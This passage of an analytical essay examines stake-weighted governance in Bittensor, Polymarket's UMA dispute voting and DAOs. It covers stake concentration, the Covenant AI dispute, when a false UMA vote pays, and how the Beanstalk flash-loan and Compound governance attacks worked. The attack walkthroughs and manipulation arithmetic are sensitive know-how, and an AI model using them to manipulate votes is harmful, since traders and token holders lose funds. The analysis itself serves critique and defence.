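| 0.6 | The two smaller ones | 45% |
| 0.2 | All three | 100% |

Only 0.2 has the backing of half the stake, so the software cuts the other two scores to 0.2. The miner's pay depends on the average of the scores after cutting, weighted by stake, as a share of the total for all miners. That average is 0.2. Without the cut it would have been

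0.55 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.425

The largest holder alone has determined the measured quality of the work. Its score of 0.2 may be correct, and the other two validators may be friends of the miner. But the rule compares scores only with one another, so a lazy or malicious majority holder would have had the same effect as a careful one. A majority holder can also favour a miner. If the largest validator had given 0.9 and the others 0.6 and 0.2, the software would not have reduced any score, and the average would have been 0.705.

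The rule does stop a minority from overpaying its own miners. If a validator with 30 percent of the stake gives its own worthless miner 0.9, and the others give it 0.05, the miner's score falls to 0.05. The validator can also lose income, because validators earn through "bonds", running averages of the support they have given to miners, and the rule can discount any support above the consensus. In Bittensor's analysis, a validator's scores add up to 1, so favoring its own miner leaves fewer points for miners who earn more. Only about a tenth of the running average comes from the latest round, which limits the profit from sudden changes.

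A minority has more influence when it marks miners down. It cannot lower the consensus score, but its own low score still enters the average. If validators with 45 percent of the stake give 0 to a miner that the rest score at 0.6, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

Bittensor's guarantees assume that honest validators hold most of the stake, but even an honest majority can lose part of its share. Bittensor simulated honest participants with 60 percent of the stake facing a united group of cheats, and measured how much of the useful work the honest side had to supply to keep its share. It had to supply 60 percent when the scores had no random variation, and 73 percent when they varied by 40 percent of their average. The rule therefore protects honest participants less on tasks where quality is a matter of opinion, because scores vary more on those tasks.

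Bittensor also plans an optional alternative called Null Consensus, which bases miners' pay on the scores of the validator with the most stake. Suppose the three validators had given the same scores as before but held 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake. Under Yuma Consensus, a score of 0.6 would have had 60 percent of the stake behind it, so the largest validator could not have imposed its score of 0.2. Under Null Consensus, it could have done so with only 40 percent of the stake.

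### Who holds the stake

The scoring rule is safer when many independent parties share the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined daily records of 121,567 wallets on the 64 subnets active up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could together have reached a 51 percent majority.

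These figures include miners, who may hold little stake because they do not need it to vote. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent of wallets still held 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet. Wallets also do not match people one to one. One owner can split stake across several wallets, and a validator's large stake may come from thousands of delegators who could move it elsewhere.

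Lui and Sun also found that validators' pay closely followed their stake, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For miners, the correlation between pay and performance was only 0.1 to 0.3. They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence of concentration, because their performance scores measure agreement among validators. A validator who copied the majority without testing anything would score well. The formula for miners' pay also ignores a miner's own stake, so some miners may have a large stake because they earned well, rather than having earned well because of their stake.

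Validators copying each other's scores is a known problem on Bittensor, because honest testing costs money and validators earn more when their scores agree. The network can encrypt new scores for a time, which makes them harder to copy, but a validator can still repeat old ones.

Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, propose a cap on how much of a wallet's stake counts. A holder could get around the cap by splitting the stake among several wallets, as with quadratic voting. Their data stop just before an upgrade that changed how the network values its subnets, so concentration in 2026 may differ.

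### Who can change the rules

A validator with 55 percent of a subnet's stake can set the subnet's scores, but neither that validator nor the subnet's owner can change the consensus threshold, κ. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, that power belongs to whoever governs the whole network, and a lower threshold would let smaller coalitions set the consensus.

At first, a single digital key controlled all such changes. Anyone who stole it could have taken over the network. The Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, then divided this power between two bodies. Bittensor's *Governance* described the arrangement in December 2024. Three foundation employees, called the triumvirate, made proposals. A senate of up to 12 validators, each with more than 2 percent of the network's stake, had to approve each one by majority. A member of the triumvirate then had to carry out the change.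 An attacker would have needed both a member of the triumvirate and most of the senate.

That division had ended by mid-2026, when the new version of Bittensor's *Governance* recorded that developers had removed the senate's voting functions from the software and that the network had no on-chain voting. The triumvirate makes changes directly through a shared wallet controlled by three foundation keys. Two signatures are enough, according to Bittensor's developer documentation. This is dual control, but all three keys belong to one foundation, so the signers may fail together, as can happen when one party appoints all the approvers.

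### Covenant AI's departure

The triumvirate's power became a public issue on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI left the network. Covenant ran three subnets and had used one to train a language model with 72 billion parameters. More than 70 contributors supplied computing power over ordinary internet connections. Comparable projects had admitted only approved participants, but *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that this one let anyone join, and that the model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in data centres. Those models were old, and TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* compares Covenant's model to Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. Covenant's model was still the best evidence that an open network could train a large model, and it had helped TAO's price rise 90 percent in March.

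Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre" in a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare wrote that Steeves controlled the triumvirate and changed the network whenever he liked, and accused Steeves of four actions against Covenant. Steeves responded to the accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

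| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | What public records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets | He had no power to suspend payments, and had only sold tokens as any holder could | The sales, the payments and any privileged command |
| He removed Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power | Little, because the chat service Discord holds the logs |
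| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure, meaning he declared it obsolete | "Not even sure what this one means" | Any public announcement that nobody has deleted |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | The size and time of the sales, but not the motive |

Dare and Steeves could both be partly right about the payments. Under that April's rule, a subnet's share of new tokens depended on how much TAO buyers put into it minus how much sellers took out. Taostats' *Tao Flow* explains that the network used a moving average of this net flow, with a half-life of 30 days, and that a subnet with a negative average received nothing. A large holder could therefore reduce or even stop a subnet's payments by selling the subnet's tokens.

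Suppose a subnet had an average inflow of 100 TAO a day. With a 30-day half-life, each new day makes up about 2.3 percent of the average. A net outflow of roughly 4,300 TAO in one day, worth about 1.3 million dollars at early April prices, would have pushed the average below zero. Steeves said he sold because Covenant's subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all the tokens meant for their miners. If investigators know which wallets are his, they can use the ledger to check whether that was true and whether his sales were big enough to matter.

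Steeves's denial that he could suspend payments is narrower than it seems. One person without the other keys could not have suspended them by command, but the triumvirate could have changed the payment rules through an upgrade. Such a command would have left a public record, and press reports of the dispute do not cite one. Dare also made the broader claim that Steeves controlled the triumvirate, which Steeves did not answer.

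The evidence for that claim comes mainly from Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day Covenant left. According to Unchained, the site alleges that infrastructure controlled by Steeves proposed, first signed and deployed 38 of the 41 upgrades since 2023. The other two keyholders allegedly signed within minutes, without public discussion. The ledger records which keys signed and when, but not who controlled a particular server or whether the other keyholders had reviewed the code privately beforehand. If they had not, the second signature protected the network against theft but did little to restrain Steeves.

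Dare had his own financial interests. TAO Daily, a news site for Bittensor's community, traced sales of about 37,000 TAO, worth about $10 million, to Dare's wallets within hours of the announcement. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* noted at the time that the sales had not been independently verified and that Dare had not addressed them. Other investors lost heavily, and the token of Covenant's main subnet fell by 63 percent in a day. The sales may discredit the way Dare left, but they don't affect who holds the keys.

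### Ownership for sale

Steeves responded to Covenant's exit by promising a way to replace subnet owners, which took effect in July 2026. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that holders who lock up a subnet's tokens gradually build up a score called conviction, and the holder with the highest score can take over a subnet that is more than a year old. Since August, the challenger alone has needed conviction equal to 18 percent of the eligible tokens.

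As in conviction voting, influence grows with time. At the July rates, a challenger who locked 25 percent of the tokens would have conviction of

25% × (1 − e^(−t/43))

after t days, and would reach 18 percent after about 55 days. The owner's own locked tokens count at once, so an owner with enough tokens can fend off a challenger. This also gives investors some protection against an owner who plans to sell out, because they can see when the owner unlocks tokens.

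The change lets wealth influence a subnet's rules as well as its scores. A new owner receives the owner's share of payments and can redefine what counts as good work. A validator that became the owner could both define good work and dominate the scoring.

The keyholders kept control of the network's own rules and can also change the terms of a takeover. An upgrade in August made takeovers cheaper, and the next one raised the cost above its earlier level. This quick correction is an argument for control by a small group. Bittensor released 11 upgrades in July and August alone, and a long public vote on each would have delayed urgent repairs. But the same group could make a takeover easier or harder while it was in progress.

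Another July reform makes the signatures more informative. An automated process tests each upgrade on a copy of the live network and checks that the version the keyholders sign matches the one it tested. xAI's published prompts lacked such a check. The automated process cannot establish whether a change is fair.

### The planned veto

In May, Steeves promised a new governance system for the summer, after which the Opentensor Foundation would dissolve, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Bittensor's list of upgrades up to October does not include the new system.

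Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, up to 20 selected people could submit proposals, and two of the triumvirate's three members would have to approve them within seven days. A second body of up to 32 members could then object. Half of its seats would go to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices and half to the largest eligible stakeholders, with new members chosen every 60 days. A proposal would take effect automatically after one or two days unless at least 51 percent voted against it. If that percentage counts all 32 seats, blocking a bad change would require 17 members to notice it, understand it and vote against it within two days.

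The second body would still be an improvement, because the foundation would not choose its members. This body could block the triumvirate but could not make proposals. The triumvirate and the proposers would remain selected groups, and any change in their membership would go through the same process, whose first steps they control.

The plan would also combine two kinds of power that are now mostly separate. Large stakeholders can control a subnet's scores without holding any of the network's keys, and the keyholders can rewrite the scoring rule without owning any tokens. Spreading stake more widely would therefore not reduce the keyholders' power, and adding keyholders would not help a miner whose largest validator scores it unfairly. The plan would give the biggest stakeholders seats in the body that reviews rule changes, including any meant to limit their influence over scores. If all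 32 seats were filled, they could not block such a change with their 16 votes alone, but they would need only one subnet owner to join them.

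## Polymarket and UMA: token holders who rule on facts

An outsider can rarely prove that a Bittensor validator scored an essay wrongly. The betting market Polymarket offers a better test of token holders as judges, because anyone can look up the answers to most of its questions. When traders dispute an answer, holders of the UMA token vote on it, and their ruling decides which bets pay. They have ruled on well over a thousand disputes, and public ledgers record both the bets and the votes. An AI project that let token holders decide whether a model had passed a safety test would apply the same method to a harder question.

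Polymarket's traders buy Yes and No shares in questions about the world. A Yes share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 12 cents suggests traders put the chance at about 12 percent. Polymarket writes each question and detailed rules for settling it.

### From a proposal to a vote

Under Polymarket's published procedure, settlement begins when somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Other people then have two hours to challenge the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer recovers the bond and earns a reward. A first challenge leads only to a second proposal. If somebody challenges that too, UMA holders debate the evidence on Discord for a day or two and then vote.

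Only holders who have staked their tokens can vote, and votes count in proportion to stake, as on Bittensor. According to UMA's *FAQs*, voters submit scrambled answers during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24, so nobody can read another person's vote before committing their own. An answer wins if 65 percent of all staked tokens back it. UMA's *DVM 2.0* also sets a minimum turnout of 5 million tokens. A vote that falls short moves to the next round, so a bloc with more than 35 percent of the stake can delay any ruling. Voters who back the losing answer or do not vote lose 0.1 percent of their stake, and the winning voters share the proceeds.

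This procedure divides the duties among separate roles. Polymarket sets the rules, proposers supply an answer, challengers check it, token holders decide, and software pays the winning bets. But the same trader can bet on a question, propose the answer and vote in the dispute. Polymarket could forbid this but would have trouble enforcing the ban, because a trader can bet from one wallet and vote from another, and the ledger does not record who owns each wallet.

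### Voting with the expected majority

UMA treats the majority's answer as the correct one. Suppose a voter believes that the majority will choose Yes with probability q. The voter gains r by ending up in the majority and loses s by ending up in the minority. Voting Yes is then worth

qr − (1 − q)s

on average, and voting No is worth

(1 − q)r − qs

Yes is the better choice whenever q is greater than one half. The probability that Yes is true does not appear in either expression. A voter who is 95 percent sure the true answer is No, but thinks the majority will probably say Yes, can expect to earn more by voting Yes.

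UMA says that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority". It argues that this leads them to the truth, because people who cannot see each other's votes will expect everyone else to give the true answer. Game theorists call an answer chosen in this way a Schelling point. The argument works well for the score of a football match, where no other answer stands out. It is weaker when the facts are unclear, and weaker still when voters can find out how others intend to vote.

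UMA voters can often predict how others will vote. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for *Barron's*, describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Chinese president Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March the odds of Yes climbed to 96.5 percent without any fresh news, apparently because someone with about 10 percent of the UMA vote had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had talked. Dozens of voters switched sides, and No won. Votes were secret throughout, but voters could judge from the announcement and Polymarket's statement how others were likely to vote.

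A voter with $10,000 staked loses only $10 for missing a single vote. But UMA holders voted on 354 Polymarket disputes in March 2026, more than 11 a day, and a voter who missed all of them would have lost about 30 percent of their stake. To avoid such losses, regular voters have to answer many questions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that a hard question takes longer to research than an easy one, yet the penalty for missing it is the same. Voters can save that time by voting with the likely majority.

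### When a false ruling pays

A voter who also bets has a stronger reason to ignore the truth. A false ruling pays such a voter when

G > P + fV

where G is the net gain from the bets, P is the penalty for the vote, V is the value of the voter's UMA tokens, and f is the fraction by which the ruling lowers the token's price.

Suppose the true answer to a question is No, and Yes shares have fallen to 5 cents. A voter with a million UMA tokens worth 50 cents each, or $500,000, buys 400,000 Yes shares for $20,000. If UMA's holders rule for Yes, the shares pay $400,000, a gain of $380,000. The scandal then lowers the price of the voter's tokens.

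| Fall in the token's price | Gain from the bets | Loss on the tokens | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $380,000 | $100,000 | $280,000 gain |
| 40 percent | $380,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 gain |
| 80 percent | $380,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 loss |

The table omits the penalty because only the losing side pays it. If the false answer wins, P is zero, and the dishonest voter collects a share of the honest voters' penalties. If the attempt fails, the voter loses $500 in penalties and the $20,000 spent on shares. If the price falls 40 percent after a success and doesn't fall after a failure, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above about 10 percent.

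UMA therefore says that its "real security" comes from the token's value. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stake, and UMA expects the price to collapse before they can sell. Liu and colleagues object that such a fall is unrelated to how much someone can gain from a particular market and does not compensate the traders who lost money. The fall also hurts all holders in proportion to their tokens, whether or not they caused it. A voter with large bets and few tokens bears little of the loss, and one who borrowed the tokens might bear none.

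A single voter still needs others to reach 65 percent. UMA says an attacker would have to acquire 65 percent of all tokens. Devor puts the total value of the tokens at roughly $46 million in May 2026, so that share would be worth about $30 million, and buying so many would drive the price up. But UMA's voting rule counts only staked tokens. If holders had staked a quarter of the supply, a bloc with about $7.5 million worth could decide a vote. Not everyone in the bloc has to be a conspirator, since voters who merely follow the expected majority will add their stake without being paid.

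Trading in a market can far exceed the total value of the token that secures it. In mid-2025, a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit drew $242 million in trading when all UMA tokens were worth $95 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The comparison exaggerates the danger of manipulation, because trading volume counts the same share each time it changes hands. A manipulator can win only as much as other traders stand to lose, and must first find people willing to sell shares in the wrong outcome cheaply.

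### A wrong ruling and an unclear question

Liu and colleagues' main example is a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed settling it as Yes although no qualifying agreement existed, and a challenger objected. UMA's voters had the option of ruling that the proposal came too early, but the market settled as Yes.

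Many traders blamed a large token holder for manipulating the vote. According to a rival account, nobody manipulated it, and the large holders who vote in nearly every dispute decided this one carelessly. Public evidence shows that the ruling was wrong but not why the voters made it. Carelessness is plausible, since a voter gains little by studying any one dispute. It is not much more reassuring than manipulation, because the traders who bet on No lost their money either way, and anyone who can predict a careless ruling can bet on it.

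The June 2026 dispute over the company Strategy was different because both sides agreed on what had happened. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a large holder of bitcoin formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. Traders who had bet on Yes said the sale met the deadline. Their opponents answered that nobody could have confirmed it before the deadline.

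Polymarket settled the argument before UMA's token holders voted by adding a note to the market on 1 June that read, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Two days later, 98.6 percent of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the voters had no choice because Polymarket had written the answer into the rules. Trading on the question had exceeded $60 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). The same question with a deadline of 30 June had already settled as Yes without a dispute.

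The near-unanimous vote suggests that voters were following the note rather than weighing two reasonable readings of the original question. Honest voters who owned no bets would probably have reached the same result. The problem was in the fifth duty, setting the rules, because Polymarket clarified its standard after the evidence had arrived, like a board that changes its safety limit after seeing the test results. Polymarket's policy forbids clarifications that alter a question's basic intent, but UMA's voters cannot easily enforce that limit when each expects the others to follow the note.

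Better drafting would prevent some of these disputes. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of blockchain betting markets, lists common faults in the wording of questions. Some questions depend on a borderline category, such as whether Zelenskyy's jacket and trousers made a suit. Others have no authoritative source, as when the United States and Iran gave conflicting accounts of a strike on a nuclear site. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". The survey also suggests announcing a clarification in advance and cancelling open orders before it appears, so that traders who have not read it do not lose money to those who have.

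### Who votes, and what they have bet

Three news organisations examined UMA's voters in 2026 by matching votes with bets on the public ledgers. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, covered a year of voting. It linked at least 60 percent of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In nearly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. The one-in-five figure matters more than the 60 percent because having a Polymarket account does not in itself create a conflict of interest.

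Devor found conflicts far more often. In 36 of 50 disputes (72 percent) that he randomly sampled from a four-month period, at least one voter held a bet on the question. The sample is small, but chance alone would not produce 72 percent if the true rate were 20. The two newspapers probably differed in the period they covered, how they linked wallets or what they counted as a stake. Both could also have missed voters who bet from wallets that nobody can connect to them.

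In all 36 disputes, the voters with bets voted the way they had bet. This doesn't show that the bets corrupted their votes, because an honest trader who believes the answer is Yes will both buy Yes shares and vote Yes. To show corruption, a researcher would need cases in which the evidence clearly favoured one answer and voters who had bet on the other still voted for their bets. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any of the outcomes. His claim covers only the votes those voters cast with their own tokens, and they could still have swayed others on Discord.

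Bloomberg found that, of more than 6,400 addresses that had voted in three years, nine accounted for nearly half of the voting power and sided with the winners in almost every dispute, according to Coinlive. The nine may win because they are big enough to decide the result, or because they are good at judging facts or at guessing what the majority will say. Their record alone does not show which of these explanations apply. As on Bittensor, one person may also own several of the addresses.

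In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five language models the rules of 259 disputed markets and had them search the web for information available before UMA's decision. The best model reached the same answer as UMA in 232 cases, or 90 percent. Most rulings therefore appear to match what a reader of the public evidence would conclude. But agreement with a model does not prove a ruling right, and a high average could hide the few cases in which somebody had enough at stake to interfere.

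### The defence of the system

Polymarket's main defence is that disputes are rare. Only 0.21 percent of its markets went to a UMA vote in the year before Devor's article. Wen and colleagues, who included challenges that never reached a vote, found that 558 of 140,582 markets, or 0.4 percent, had been challenged. Many challenges are also routine. In the data Liu and colleagues studied, more than half arose because somebody had proposed an answer too early.

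The share of money in dispute is a better measure of the risk than the share of markets in dispute, which counts a market on a minor tennis match the same as one on a war. Bloomberg found that disputes become more frequent as trading volume rises, and the contracts in dispute in April 2026 had drawn more than $1 billion, according to Outlook Money's *Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket*. Manipulators would also choose large markets, since the profit from a small one could not cover the loss on their tokens.

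The other defence is that people who follow a subject closely enough to judge a dispute, such as whether an interim agreement ends a war, often bet on it. A voter known as Scout told the *Journal* that he routinely bets on the disputes he helps to settle, and Webull reports that he defended the practice. If UMA could exclude everyone with a bet, it might be left with voters who knew less and copied others more. AI companies face the same problem in finding evaluators who understand their models but have no ties to the companies. Traders' knowledge is a good reason to let them submit evidence and argue on Discord, but a weaker reason to give them a vote, because uninvolved voters can read their arguments.

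Polymarket also argues that the penalties discourage voters from supporting an answer they know to be false, regardless of their own bets. But only the losing side of a vote pays a penalty, and at 0.1 percent of a voter's stake, it is far too small to do this.

### The reform of August 2025

UMA's token holders approved a change on 6 August 2025 that restricts who may propose an answer, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Under the original terms, given in UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), Polymarket could limit proposals on any market to a list of approved addresses. Only 37 addresses met the default requirement of at least 20 proposals in three months with an accuracy above 95 percent.

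UMA wanted to stop beginners from submitting wrong or premature answers. Some had been encouraged to do so by people who then challenged their proposals for profit, since a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond. The 37 addresses had made 96 percent of recent proposals and were right 99.7 percent of the time, while everyone else was right 85.8 percent of the time. The other proposers had therefore made 4 percent of the proposals but about two thirds of the mistakes.

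The list was soon too short to settle every kind of market quickly, so UMA lowered the requirement to five proposals in six months while keeping the 95 percent accuracy threshold. By November 2025 the list had grown to 177 addresses. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent in the first month compared with August. One month is a short test, and the mix of questions may also have changed, but one would expect a fall of that size from removing the least accurate proposers.

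The reform also gave Polymarket more control over the early steps. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), which the token holders approved, lets Polymarket adjust the bond and the challenge period before anyone proposes an answer. Changing the program itself requires two keys, one held by Polymarket and the other by Risk Labs, the organisation that develops UMA. This dual control involves two organisations with different interests, whereas one foundation holds all of Bittensor's keys. It does not cover the list of proposers, which Risk Labs manages at its own discretion, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*.

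Anyone may still challenge an answer, and token holders still make the final ruling. UMA said the reform would preserve both principles and was meant to save voters' time. A bolder change was unlikely because token holders had to approve the reform, and their power to settle disputes gives the token much of its value. The rule screens proposers for accuracy but does not check whether voters have bet on the outcome, and nobody reviews the vote afterwards. It could have kept a premature answer like the one about Ukraine's minerals from reaching the voters, but it did nothing about the wording of the Strategy question.

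Polymarket cannot overturn a UMA ruling. It once announced that UMA had got an answer wrong and refunded traders at its own expense, but the ruling stood. Liu and colleagues propose a second review, in which anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take the stake of the voters behind a false answer and use it to compensate traders who lost money because of it. This would make the penalty large enough to matter, but traders would depend on whoever appointed the reviewer.

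Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, rules on its own markets without token holders, so its users must trust the company. Polymarket does not use UMA on its newer platform for American customers, but still uses it on its international platform, which handles most of its trading. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the UMA process is open to manipulation. In early December 2026, a market on bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's unknown inventor entered final review after two challenges, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

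## Attacks on token votes and the vetoes added against them

UMA's token holders decide who wins a bet. In many other DAOs, token holders can vote to move the organisation's money or change its rules, and a hostile bloc needs to win only one such vote. An attacker won one at Beanstalk in 2022 with borrowed tokens, and a bloc won one at Compound in 2024 with tokens it had gathered over months. DAOs defend themselves with delays, vetoes and exit rights, but some of these defences give power to another small group.

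### Beanstalk's borrowed majority

Beanstalk ran a stablecoin, a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. Users earned votes by depositing coins in a pool called the Silo. In an emergency, a proposal could take effect at once if it was at least 24 hours old and two thirds of the votes supported it. The program based the vote count on the deposits in the Silo when it ran.

*Flash loan governance vulnerability* (Stephens) reconstructs the attack. On 16 April 2022 the attacker deposited enough coins to submit two proposals. One offered $250,000 to a Ukrainian relief fund and drew most of the attention. The other told Beanstalk to run a program at an address that was still empty, so voters could not read what it would do. A day later the attacker took out a flash loan of more than a billion dollars. A flash loan needs no security because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction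 or the whole transaction fails. The attacker exchanged the money for coins that the Silo accepted and deposited them, which gave the attacker about 79 percent of the votes. The hidden program then sent the Silo's assets to the attacker, who repaid the loan. Fortune (2022) reports that emptying the account took 13 seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

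Beanstalk had a 24-hour delay, but it applied to the proposal, not the votes, so coins deposited seconds earlier counted as much as coins deposited months earlier. The delay did not help reviewers either, because the program they needed to read did not yet exist.

The developers also had emergency powers. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) says they shut off voting and paused the system, but by then the money was gone. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the firm that had audited the code said the version in use differed from the one it had checked, which the developers disputed. If the auditor was right, Beanstalk had the same problem as xAI in July 2025, when Grok ran on a different prompt from the one the public could inspect.

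### Compound's narrow vote

Compound is a lending service governed by holders of the COMP token. A proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. In May 2024 a group called the Golden Boys asked for 92,000 COMP from the DAO's treasury to invest in a vault it had created. The security firm OpenZeppelin noticed that five wallets had just delegated 228,000 COMP to the new delegate behind the proposal, and that all five had obtained their tokens from the same exchange. Including its own tokens, the delegate had 325,333 votes, 81 percent of the 400,000 needed, as Haig reports in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*.

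The group was linked to a large trader known as Humpy. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) reports that Humpy had used a big holding at another DAO, Balancer, to profit from a "money printing pool" until a vote shut it down.

Compound's voters rejected the May proposal and, in July, a second version by 578,660 votes to 118,530 (Tally, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024). On 24 July the group tried again and raised its request to 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. This version passed on 28 July with 51.84 percent of the votes, according to Haig's *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*.

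The bloc had followed the rules. It presented the transfer as an investment that would earn interest for Compound, and had redesigned the vault so that Compound's voters had to authorise each deposit and withdrawal. Humpy called the accusations of theft unfounded, according to *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*. But security researchers had warned that putting COMP in the vault would mean giving up its votes. If the vault's managers could have cast those votes, the 499,000 tokens would have met the 400,000 minimum on their own. Compound could then have withdrawn the money only through a vote in which those managers were the largest bloc.

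A delay between the vote and its execution left a little time to bargain. On 29 July Bryan Colligan, Compound's head of business development, offered to pay 30 percent of the service's current and future reserves to people who staked COMP if Humpy cancelled the transfer by midnight. Otherwise, Compound would use a multisig, a wallet that needs several people's signatures, to install a new voting program that stripped the delegate of power. Humpy cancelled the transfer.

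OpenZeppelin, which advised Compound on security, says the result protected $24 million. The settlement also rewarded the bloc, since large holders would receive most of the new payments if they staked their tokens. It came about partly because insiders who had lost the vote threatened to set it aside.

### Counting tokens held earlier

A snapshot counts the tokens each holder had at an earlier moment. This prevents anyone from voting with flash-loaned tokens, which are borrowed and returned within one transaction. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) examined 28 incidents in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* and found that many DAOs also leave time between the proposal and the snapshot for passive holders to delegate their votes. A snapshot would have stopped the attack on Beanstalk but not Compound's bloc, which already held its tokens.

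A DAO called Indexed Finance survived two attacks in November 2023, partly because late buyers could not vote. The first attacker bought tokens, proposed to take over the funds, voted and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. Anyone could have cancelled the proposal after the sale, but nobody did, and opponents only narrowly voted it down. Six days later, a second attacker bought enough tokens to win a vote. By then the community had proposed moving the funds to a program that nobody controlled, where they would be lost for good, and the second attacker had bought too late to vote on that proposal. The attacker gave up in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the DAO's survival to luck and unorthodox proposals.

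Some DAOs go further and make voters lock up their tokens. At Curve, a trading service, a holder's voting weight is

w = a × t / t_max

where a is the number of tokens, t is how long the holder agrees to lock them and t_max is four years. A thousand tokens locked for four years carry as much weight as 4,000 locked for one. The rule should favour people who will still hold tokens when the consequences of a vote arrive.

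Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, found that holders locked their tokens for an average of 3.5 more years, but that other services had separated voting power from the commitment to stay locked. One of them, Convex, held 45 percent of all locked tokens and let its customers trade claims on them. Curve's voters decide which trading pools receive newly issued tokens, and an open market pays people to vote for particular pools. After the market's early months, a pool's share of these payments correlated almost perfectly with its share of the votes (0.99). Payments totalled $248 million by March 2023. Locking prevents people from borrowing tokens overnight to vote, but they can still pay for votes.

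### Turnout, concentration and trusted delegates

A delay between a vote and its execution is useful only if someone reads the proposal in the meantime. Of 9,551 addresses with locked Curve tokens, 27 percent voted on how to distribute new tokens, and they could be paid for voting. Proposals to add new pools drew votes from an average of 24 addresses.

Low participation also makes an attack cheaper. Feichtinger and colleagues compared 26 DAOs and found that the treasury was fairly often worth more than all the tokens delegated for voting. This comparison exaggerates the profit from an attack, because treasuries consist largely of the DAO's own token, whose price would collapse after a theft. Excluding that token, the treasury was rarely worth more than the delegated tokens.

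Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello (2026), in *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms*, studied 31 systems in which holders can delegate their votes. They found 15 attempts by outsiders to take a treasury through a vote, and 10 succeeded. The attackers usually began with a proposal that changed who held certain powers or how many votes later proposals needed, then tried to take the money in a second vote. Most of the successful attempts happened where few people were paying attention. Where users were active, they warned one another and sold their tokens, which reduced what the attacker could gain.

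Fabi and colleagues also model what happens when holders rely on a delegate. Checking a delegate takes effort, and a holder will make that effort only if the delegate might be dishonest and the holder's vote might matter. After each vote in which the delegate behaves well, holders revise the odds of dishonesty:

new odds = old odds × (1 − q)

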